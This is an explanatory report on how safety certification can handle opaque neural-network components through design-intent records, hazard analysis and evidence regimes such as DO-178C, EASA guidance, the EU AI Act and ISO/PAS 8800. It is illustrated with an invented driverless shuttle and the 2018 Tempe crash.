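# Certifying opaque AI systems from design-intent and hazard documentation

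## What certification requires and what opacity removes

Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a system meets stated requirements. It includes procedures such as type approval, conformity assessment and market authorisation. Most of these procedures were developed for machines and programs that engineers design piece by piece, so an inspector who wants to know why a brake came on can find the part or line of code that applied it. In an opaque system, nobody can trace outputs through understandable steps to particular inputs or requirements. The usual example is a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from written rules.

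### Who applies and who decides

Aviation has certified software for decades, and much of the vocabulary of certification comes from it. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The applicant is the company that wants approval and must produce the evidence. The assessor is the person or body that judges the evidence.

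Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, made an early application to certify a neural network, a small one that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the company sent the FAA a paper describing the network and its operational design domain (the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work), the training data and process, and the test results. The company and the FAA then agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is the applicant's account, and the success it describes is modest. Because the function only advises and the pilot can ignore it, it sat at level D on a scale that runs from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, down to E. A certificate is always a finding about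 one use under stated conditions, so the same network would need a new application if it were connected to the autopilot.

### A shuttle with two ways of braking

The example from here on is an invented driverless shuttle, and all its figures are illustrative. The shuttle carries passengers round a business park on a fixed route at up to 20 km/h. A neural network takes each picture from a forward camera and returns a box for each pedestrian it detects. When a box is in or close beside the shuttle's path, the control software slows or stops the shuttle.

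A separate radar channel can also brake. The radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a short hand-written program applies the brakes if that distance is too small, regardless of the camera network's output. The radar program cannot tell a person from a litter bin, and it reacts only to things already in the path, so the system relies on the camera network to respond to a child on the kerb who is about to step out. An engineer can explain the radar channel, but it covers less than the opaque camera channel.

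### The chain from hazard to test

The radar program is conventional software, and its paperwork shows how certification normally works. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second. If half a second passes before the brakes bite, and they then slow the vehicle by 3 metres per second every second, it travels 2.8 metres and then another 5.1, or about 8 in all. The engineers choose a threshold of 10. Their records run like this:

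1. Hazard H1: the shuttle is moving, and not braking, with an object inside its stopping distance.
2. Requirement R1: the radar channel shall stop the shuttle before it reaches any object that the radar reports in its path.
3. Detailed requirement R1.1: when the radar reports an object in the path at less than 10 metres, the program shall command full braking.
4. Code: `if in_path and distance < 10 then brake := full`, with the comment `R1.1` above it.
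5. Tests: an object in the path at 9 metres gives full braking; in the path at 11 metres, none; beside the path at 9 metres, none.

A hazard here is a system state that, combined with particular conditions outside the system, can lead to harm. H1 can lead to harm only if the object is a person. R1 and R1.1 are safety requirements, testable conditions that engineers place on a component because of a hazard in the whole system. The trace between requirement and code is as simple as item 4 suggests. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a typical trace as a comment above a function giving the requirement's number. The comment proves nothing by itself, but writing it forces someone to think about why the code is there.

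An assessor can walk this chain in either direction. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's software projects, obliges managers of the more critical ones to keep two-way links between hazards, requirements, design, code and tests. Going forwards, the assessor finds requirements that nobody implemented. Going backwards, the assessor finds "orphan" elements, which do something that no requirement asks for. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, such code is a certification finding even if it works correctly, as Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains. (He is promoting a framework of his own for AI governance documents, but on this point his account of the standard agrees with older ones.)

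Tests written from the requirements can, however, miss code that no requirement describes, such as a branch a programmer added to ignore the radar in a maintenance mode. Engineers therefore run these tests, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests executed. They must explain any code the tests didn't reach. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) present the coverage measures in order of strength in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Statement coverage requires only that every statement run at least once. The first of the three radar tests achieves this alone, and it would still pass if the programmer had typed `or` for `and`. Modified condition/decision coverage, which is required for level A aviation software, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The three radar tests meet this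 requirement, and two of them would fail if the programmer had made that typing error.

The stricter measure is also practical. It generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* inputs, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, that is 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take about 22 years to run at a hundred per second.

### Where learning breaks the chain

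The first link holds for the camera. "The detector shall detect pedestrians in or near the path" is a good requirement, and it traces up to a hazard as R1 does. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a paper on the road-vehicle safety standard, makes the same observation about high-level requirements for learned components.

The problem starts one step down, where R1.1 should be. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. People recognise one another partly by rules and partly from examples, and nobody has written the rules out in full. Aravantinos and Diehl develop this into an argument that is close to a proof. A detailed requirement, in DO-178C's sense, is one from which a programmer can write the code without further information. If engineers could write such requirements for pedestrian detection, they could program the detector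 by hand. They use a network because they can't write them.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concedes that ISO 26262's clauses on software requirements are "not directly satisfiable" for learned components, but proposes that developers still write the strongest partial specification they can. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Such a rule will reject some false bounding boxes, but it doesn't help when the network returns no box for a child, which is the failure that matters most on the shuttle.

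Instead of detailed requirements, the developer has a training dataset, a network architecture and the settings of the training run. Tracing these to the requirement does little to justify them. If the requirement concerns urban streets, every picture in the dataset shows an urban street and traces to it, so, as Aravantinos and Diehl point out, the trace justifies no picture in particular. They suggest an extra document that divides the domain into parts, such as roundabouts and one-way streets, to which individual pictures can be traced. This improves the upper half of the chain. The lower half stays broken because training changes the weights, which are numbers in memory, and does not write code. The shuttle's detector does run on code, but no line of it implements "detect a pedestrian". The code multiplies and adds, and much the same code would run if the weights had come from pictures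 of bicycles or tumours.

Opacity also removes the backward check, which traces each piece of code to a requirement. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. If a programmer had written `if snow then bear`, a reviewer would have found that the line had no requirement behind it and removed it as an orphan. In a neural network, the same rule is spread across weights that also serve other functions, so a reviewer can't trace each weight to a requirement.

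Structural coverage suffers most visibly. Every picture passes through the same arithmetic, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Researchers have devised substitutes such as neuron coverage, which counts the artificial neurons that a set of tests activates. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as a variant of statement coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two test inputs activated every neuron in LeNet-1, a network that reads handwritten digits, and that wrong behaviour still turned up after coverage was complete. LeNet-1 is tiny and old, and stricter measures exist, including an adaptation of modified condition/decision coverage. The *Overview* expects measures of this family to be more likely to enter certification because they resemble the established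 ones. The resemblance seems superficial. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that "exercised" in the conventional scheme means that a test ran the code *and* compared its behaviour with the requirement to which the code traces. A neuron has no such requirement, so activating it does not check whether it behaves correctly.

The remaining option is to test the detector on pictures. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite test set can certify correctness over a very large input space, but this is also true of the radar program. A radar test at 9 metres covers every distance under 10 because the code shows that the program treats them alike, whereas a correct box on one picture of a woman with a pram is evidence about other such pictures only if we assume that the network behaves smoothly between examples. Safety then depends on that assumption, according to the National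 Academies' report. For some small networks, mathematical proof can replace the assumption. A tool called Reluplex, for example, proved ten properties of early networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The National Academies' report concludes that formal methods do not scale to large networks and that verification therefore has to rely on testing.

The problem is that nobody can derive the shuttle network's output boxes from the requirement. Zietsman puts much of the blame on randomness, but he also quotes a better diagnosis from CoDANN II, a European aviation report, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The network itself does not behave randomly. Its weights are fixed before the shuttle leaves the depot, and it returns the same boxes whenever it receives the same picture.

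### Three things called traceability

Applicants and assessors can talk past each other here, because "traceability" names at least three different relations.

The first sense of traceability is the chain just described, from requirement to implementation. It is the sense closest to the ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 definition quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), which describes a relationship between things such as requirements, system elements and tests. Opacity breaks this chain below the top-level requirement.

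Another kind of traceability runs from an output back to the inputs that produced it. If the radar channel brakes for no apparent reason, an engineer can read off the distance, see that it was 9.4 metres, and point to the line of code that compared it with 10. For the camera network, the engineer can print all the millions of multiplications between the picture and the box and still not understand why the network produced that box. Opacity therefore damages this kind of traceability as well.

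The third traces a decision to a logged record of which software version was running, what the sensors delivered, what command went to the brakes and when, and who approved the release. EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, calls for recorded data to support accident investigation, and for documentation of the whole training process so that each model version can be traced to a known dataset and training run. A shuttle operator could do all of this without understanding the network.

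Records identify the exact system tested only if someone arranges for them to, though. Azarang describes a software pipeline in which all fourteen evidence records for a release had an empty field where the tested item should have been identified. He also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for building and deploying software and AI models, and found none whose default record permanently identifies the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings. His paper is a single-author preprint that relies on vendors' documentation, and a shuttle with frozen weights is a simpler case than most he considered. Still, an assessor who hears that a system is "fully traceable" should ask which of the three relations the applicant means, because a complete log can establish that network version 4.2 returned no box at 14:03:07 without showing why.

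### Two kinds of evidence

With the first two relations damaged, applicants offer two sorts of material in their place.

One consists of documents about the system, which describe what it was built to do and how it could hurt someone. The design intent records what the system is for, where it may operate, what it must not do, and why its makers built it as they did. Those reasons and the rejected alternatives make up the design rationale. The hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards, their causes, their severity and the measures against them. For the shuttle, these documents would explain why the radar channel is separate from the camera and what happens if the network misses someone at the kerb. Engineers can write all this, and an assessor can check much of it, without interpreting the network's weights, but the documents don't show that the weights conform to them. The documents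 belong in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

The other sort comes from the model itself and shows which inputs affected a given output. An input attribution method scores each input's contribution to one output. For a camera picture, the inputs are pixels, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the scene. The National Academies' report calls for this kind of tool so that engineers can catch shortcuts like the snow behind the bears. On the shuttle, a heatmap might suggest that the network detects people at the crossing largely by the painted stripes, in which case it could miss people who cross elsewhere. That inference is only as good as the map's fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually does. Even a perfectly accurate map covers only one picture and one output. It doesn't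 show whether the shuttle was required to stop for the person in the picture, or what the shuttle does when the network returns nothing.

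## Deciding what an applicant must show

An assessor should look at the design before asking for any documents. If a component that people can read would do the same job as an opaque one, using it lets people trace each requirement to its implementation, so nobody has to find a substitute for that tracing. The best-known arguments about choosing between readable and opaque components come from courts and hospitals.

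### Whether to accept an opaque component

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues for refusing such components in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An interpretable model, in her sense, lets people follow how it reaches an output, as a short list of if-then rules does. The usual alternative is to keep the black box and build a second, simpler model to explain it by approximating it. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the rest.

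She also argues that people often lose nothing by giving up the black box. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and which may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a rule list using only age, sex and previous offences predicted about as well as COMPAS. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can apply it by hand, and a defendant can check the inputs for errors, such as a mistyped date of birth.

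The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. Theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London concludes that careful testing of outcomes deserves more trust than a plausible account of causes, and that insisting on explanations at the expense of accuracy would harm patients. He still wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable.

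Rudin and London disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rudin would bar a black box where an interpretable model performs as well, and London defends one that performs better, so the choice in practice depends largely on how often the interpretable model is worse. With tables of meaningful quantities, such as ages and offences, the gap in performance is often negligible. Interpretable models are harder to build for pictures, because a single pixel means almost nothing and, as Aravantinos and Diehl argued, engineers can't write out the rules for recognising a pedestrian. Rudin and her collaborators have built image classifiers that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. These are easier to inspect, but a neural network still computes the similarity, so a reader can see which parts it matched but not why it scored them as similar.

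London's comparison with drugs is also weaker for the shuttle. A doctor can watch a patient and stop the treatment, but nobody aboard the shuttle can overrule the detector. The tolerable failure rate is also much lower, since a drug may be good even if it fails one patient in five, while missing one pedestrian in five would be unacceptable. Outcome testing can still support the detector, but only for conditions like those tested, and preferably with something else to limit the damage when it fails.

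Rudin's milder proposal suits an assessor better than a ban. It would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. For the shuttle, one such alternative is to remove the camera network, keep the radar and limit the speed to 8 km/h. With the same half-second delay and brakes, the shuttle would stop in just under 2 metres instead of 8. It still wouldn't react to a child on the kerb, but it would need far less warning. On an illustrative 2-kilometre loop, the trip would take 15 minutes instead of 6. The applicant may have good reasons for rejecting that design and should give them in the design rationale, where the assessor can ask whether saving nine minutes justifies an opaque component.

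### How potential harm raises the demand for evidence

If the assessor accepts the network, the amount of evidence should depend on what its failure could do. DO-178C does this with its levels from A to E. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 rates each hazard for severity (up to 3), how often the dangerous situation arises (exposure, up to 4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (controllability, up to 3). The standard uses a table to combine these ratings, but adding them gives the same results. A total of 10 gives the strictest integrity level, D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

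Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a child who is about to step off the kerb. An assessor might give severity 3 because the child could die, exposure 4 because people walk beside the route on every trip, and controllability 3 because there is no driver and the child has little chance of getting clear. That makes level D. If the applicant persuades the assessor that the low speed justifies severity 2, the level drops to C. (These ratings are illustrative.)

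This difference has practical consequences for conventional software. For example, ISO 26262 recommends modified condition/decision coverage at level C and highly recommends it at level D. The stronger recommendation achieves very little for the detector, because an assessor can learn almost nothing about a neural network from structural coverage.

Aviation's newer framework also considers how much people rely on the system. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that assurance should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance. An AI tool needs its own qualification if people use its outputs unchecked in safety-related work, but may not need it if someone fully and independently checks them.

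The same reasoning is useful for the shuttle, although EASA does not regulate shuttles. The applicant may argue that the detector needs less evidence because the radar channel checks the camera. But nothing checks the network in the case of the child on the kerb, so the assessor should not accept less evidence for that case.

### IEEE 7001 and what certifiers receive

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, so it binds nobody unless a regulator or a contract adopts it. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), it was published on 4 March 2022 and is free to read. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which rates transparency from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable), separately for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.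 Each level from 1 upwards is a yes-or-no test of whether the system has a particular property.

For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive version of it. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if...?" Certifiers instead receive, at the lowest level, a technical specification and documents showing how the manufacturer verified and validated the system. Higher levels may add source code and everything needed to repeat the verification and validation, which for a learned system includes details of what the training data contained and where it came from.

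Two invented products illustrate what the middle levels mean for certifiers. A robot teddy bear reaches level 2 with a toy-safety certificate and descriptions of the system and its validation. The manufacturer of a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals aims for level 3, so it must also supply a simulation of the robot.

Users thus get explanations of individual actions, while certifiers get documents and the means to repeat the tests. That division seems right for the shuttle, because an assessor who can rerun the detector on ten thousand pictures will learn about many more situations than one who receives a reason for a single box. But repeating tests doesn't make the network understandable. The drafters asked whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behaviour, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels of verification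 for learning systems remain a research problem.

An assessor can learn very little from a claim of compliance, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for one group. A robot with only a user manual would qualify. The assessor should ask what level the system reaches for certifiers and, as the drafters recommend, why a higher level is unnecessary.

### EASA's two kinds of explanation

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, contains the most detailed demands for aviation. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which act together with a person under human oversight. EASA states in the foreword that this guidance is not definitive, but that applicants and authorities can use it to prepare approvals until formal rules exist.

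The applicant starts with the design and hazard documents, which make up the trustworthiness analysis. They describe the application and its operational design domain, then assess safety, information security and ethics. Next, the applicant provides "learning assurance", which is evidence that it controlled the data, the training and the testing. EASA uses this evidence as its main substitute for the lower half of the requirements chain.

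The Concept Paper covers explainability in two places because different people need explanations for different purposes. Development and post-operational explainability comes under assurance and is for the engineers who build the system, the authority that approves it and the investigators who may later examine an accident. Operational explainability comes under human factors, alongside interface design and error management, and is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

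One use case in Issue 2 is a camera system that guides landings. The pilot has seconds to decide whether to trust it, and might need only a runway outline and a warning when confidence is low. An engineer investigating why the network loses the runway at dusk might spend a week studying heatmaps of thousands of images. The authority's needs are closer to the engineer's, but it has to judge whether the engineer's conclusions support approval. Even a well-designed display that reassures a pilot is therefore poor evidence for an assessor.

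In the conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities begin by asking an applicant for the intended function, operational limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring plans, rather than for explanations, and only then discuss the route to approval. Its sample questions include what the system should *not* be used for, which the design intent ought to state.

Guidance can become binding on an individual applicant through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a novel feature that the ordinary rules don't cover. EASA wrote one because existing rules for small aeroplanes had no adequate provisions on explainability or ethics. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's Concept Paper, a guidance document.

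EASA is still developing general rules. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation, had not appeared either.

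Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026) is also a draft. It was published on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. It extends the framework to further techniques and to Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the end user may be remote or absent. The shuttle would belong at that level if it flew. With nobody on board to act on an operational explanation, the applicant must rely more on the explanations for engineers and authorities, and on the tests.

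### The unpublished aviation standard

EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and its American counterpart SAE International are drafting the industry's response to EASA's objectives, a joint standard numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. They want authorities to recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance (EUROCAE, 2026), which would give applicants an agreed way to satisfy the rule. An applicant who chose another way would have to persuade the authority that it was good enough.

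EUROCAE and SAE have not yet published the standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. In August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. By April 2026 the target had moved to the third quarter of that year. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Companion reports with use cases and supporting information are due six months later, so the first applicants may have to work from the standard without them.

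The title has changed too. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a "process standard" for products implementing AI, but the title on the working group's page now refers to "considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning. The change may mean little, since DO-178C also has "considerations" in its title and applicants treat it as close to compulsory. For now, an applicant can claim compliance only with a named draft of ED-324, and the assessor should record which one.

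### The AI Act's file and its instructions

The AI Act's heaviest documentation duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain safety components of regulated products. The provider, usually the developer, has most of the duties. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. General-purpose models have separate rules.

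Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. This is a hazard analysis with follow-up, although risk under the Act also includes harm to fundamental rights.

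Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and Annex IV lists its contents, which include the intended purpose, the general logic of the system, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and what the system is designed to optimise. The provider must also describe the origin of the data, include signed and dated test reports, and set out foreseeable unintended outcomes. These requirements cover most of what this report calls design intent. Annex IV doesn't expressly require rejected alternatives, but the provider must describe decisions about trade-offs, which would include the 8 km/h shuttle.

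Article 13 is the main source of explanation requirements, and it mainly serves deployers. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that state its accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that may create risks. The provider must also supply information relevant to explaining an output "where applicable". The article does not require a heatmap or any other form of input attribution, so a provider could plausibly comply with clear instructions and honest error rates. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer.

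For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, and an authority might see the file only on request. Other procedures involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess conformity. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the Act a notified body can obtain the technical documentation, the datasets, further evidence, access to the model if other reasonable means have failed, and retraining if the training data prove inadequate. But the paper also reports that notified bodies still lack an accepted, systematic method for assessing AI like the one they have for conventional software.

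None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late preparation of technical standards among the reasons for the delay.

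The same law narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, *as determined by the provider*, is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience or performance optimisation do not count. The statement of intended purpose therefore helps determine whether the documentation duties apply, which gives a provider a reason to word it carefully. An assessor should compare the statement with what the system does. If the shuttle's maker described the detector as a "ride comfort" feature, the description would be inconsistent with the braking commands.

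### Where the shuttle falls

The Act's requirements may not apply directly to the shuttle's maker. Annex I of the Act lists regulated products in two sections. The requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, such as medical devices. For Section B products, which include aircraft and road vehicles, the European Union has to introduce the requirements through each sector's own legislation, which is why NPA 2025-07 exists. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. A slow shuttle on private land therefore falls under Section B whether the authorities class it as a road vehicle or as a machine.

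The Commission has until August 2028 to write the AI safeguards into the rules for machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to this delay. They describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They are arguing for workers' interests, but the law does leave this gap until the safeguards are written in.

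The Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap with its own requirements, which apply from 20 January 2027. Under one of them, a notified body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Neither that regulation nor the AI Act defines the term, as Locherer and colleagues note. The shuttle's weights are fixed, so its maker could argue that nothing evolves, but an assessor could reply that the behaviour came from machine learning. The applicant should settle this with the authority before building the file, since the answer may determine whether any outsider has to read the file.

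Annex IV is a sensible checklist for the shuttle even where the law doesn't require it. It covers reasons as well as descriptions, and an applicant who can't supply the reasons has probably not kept a design rationale.

### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is closer to the shuttle's engineering than the other instruments are. It covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard and must later convert or withdraw. Compliance is voluntary, but a manufacturer may require it in a supplier's contract.

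ISO/PAS 8800 mainly requires a safety case, which Locherer and colleagues call an assurance argument. The developer derives the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, makes each one measurable, and connects claims about the component to evidence, including an analysis of the causes and effects of its errors. For the shuttle, "detect pedestrians near the path" has to become a claim that specifies a miss rate, a distance and a set of lighting conditions. Locherer and colleagues consider that translation a great challenge. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't solve it, but requires the developer to write down the result so that an assessor can dispute it. The standard prescribes no single explanation method, so heatmaps can be used only as evidence for a particular claim.

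The table sets the instruments side by side as they stood in October 2026.

| Instrument and status | Documents required | Explanation required | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 (voluntary) | Specification, verification and validation evidence; at higher levels a simulation, source code and training-data provenance | Answers to "why" and "what if" questions at user levels 3 and 4 | Certifiers get the documents; users get the answers |
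| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 (guidance) | Intended use, operational design domain, safety assessment, evidence on data and training | Development and post-operational explanations; operational explanations | Engineers, authorities and investigators for the former; end users for the latter |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 (drafts) | Evidence on AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Information on function, limits and outputs, fitted to the context | Users, organisations and authorities |
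| AI Act, Articles 9 and 11 and Annex IV (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Risk management records; technical file with purpose, design rationale, data and tests | Description of the measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Authorities on request; a notified body where the procedure involves one |
| AI Act, Article 13 (same dates) | Instructions for use, with accuracy, limitations and known risks | Information relevant to explaining outputs, where applicable | Deployers |
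| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 (voluntary) | Safety case, measurable safety requirements, safety analysis | No single prescribed method | Whoever assesses the vehicle or component |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (unpublished draft) | Development and assurance evidence for machine learning; details not final | Not final | Aviation authorities |

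## Writing down and checking the design intent

A design-intent record is useful to an assessor only if it's possible to show that the system breaches it. Suppose the shuttle's maker writes that the detector "recognises pedestrians reliably in normal conditions". No picture could prove this false, because the maker can always reply that the conditions weren't normal. A usable record covers the system's purpose, its ODD, the behaviour it must never show, the maker's assumptions about people and surroundings, the choice of model and data, and the limits the maker knows about.

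### What goes into the record

The stated purpose should explain what the component adds to the system. The shuttle's detector is there to warn of people whom the radar would register too late. This description is much more useful to an assessor than "detect pedestrians" because it draws attention to the case of the child on the kerb.

Someone or something must enforce an ODD's limits. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examined the ODD of an experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the report, the federal policy that introduced the concept in 2016 called for a speed range, types of road, a geographic area and environmental conditions. Uber limited its Tempe tests to 45 mph, to mapped routes that avoided highways, and to weather short of heavy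 rain or snow, but it set no limit on darkness. Software enforced the route limit by preventing anyone from switching the system on elsewhere, while the weather limit depended on the operator's judgement. The shuttle has no operator, so if its ODD excludes heavy rain, the record must specify which sensor measures the rain and the reading at which service stops.

Some behaviour must never occur even inside the ODD. Joshua Kroll points out in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that designers of safety-critical systems start from properties that must always hold and derive requirements from them. For example, if a pilot's control must always move a surface on the wing, the surface may need several actuators in case one fails. On the shuttle, a missing box must never cancel a braking command from the radar channel.

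Assumptions are easy to leave out because they look like facts to the people who hold them. The shuttle's engineers may assume that people on the business park walk on the pavements, that parked vans stay in their bays and that someone cleans the camera every morning. An assessor can check all of these by visiting the site.

Kroll supplies a good list of questions about the choice of model and data. He would ask who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. He would also ask whether a bad outcome would have followed from any of the alternatives or only from some. The shuttle needs 8 metres to stop, and the rejected 8 km/h design would need 2. An injury to someone who steps out 5 metres ahead would therefore be a consequence of choosing the faster design, and the record should include this.

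The record ends with the system's known limits. Engineers who have tested a detector know where it does badly, perhaps with people who crouch or carry large boxes. Each limit needs a measure that addresses it or a reason for accepting it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road, away from any crosswalk. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the goal assigned to that class. It assigned no goal to pedestrians not near a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

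The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and discarded her past positions each time the class changed. It therefore predicted that someone walking steadily across the road would stand still or travel along the next lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The design then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in without alerting her. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision altogether, so it then planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

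The sensors and brakes were good enough to prevent this. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. The NTSB's figures imply that if the software had predicted her path correctly at that point, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, within the software's braking limits.

The omission was one of several causes. The NTSB also reports that the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it consistently classified someone as a pedestrian, so discarding the past positions mattered too. The official probable cause is that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road, and the contributing factors include Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk. Still, if anyone had written "we assume that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks", a reviewer familiar with city streets would have objected. Uber's test cars had driven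 that route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem.

The crash also shows why a recorded reason may not be enough. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies gave sensible reasons for this: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. But the NTSB found that Uber had not replaced everything the Volvo system did. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but the results suggest that when a design rationale justifies removing a protection, an assessor should ask what now provides that protection.

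After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable.

### One entry, before and after

The shuttle's first record might contain this defective entry:

> DI-7. The detector shall detect pedestrians at crossings and other places where they can be expected, under normal operating conditions.

The phrase "where they can be expected" repeats the Tempe assumption. The entry also gives no distance, so a detector that returned its first box only when the shuttle was 3 metres away would comply. A possible correction follows, with illustrative figures.

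| Field | DI-7, corrected |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Give warning of people whom the radar would register too late |
| Required behaviour | Return a box for every visible person in the path or within 2 metres of it, before the shuttle is 12 metres away, anywhere on the route, with or without a crossing |
| Who counts as a person | Anyone of any height, whether standing, moving, crouching or lying down, including people who push, carry or ride something |
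| ODD | Up to 20 km/h; light above 10 lux; rain below 4 mm an hour. Outside these limits, the control software stops the shuttle at the next safe place |
| Prohibited behaviour | A missing box must not cancel radar braking. One picture without a box must not make the control software discard a person detected in the picture before |
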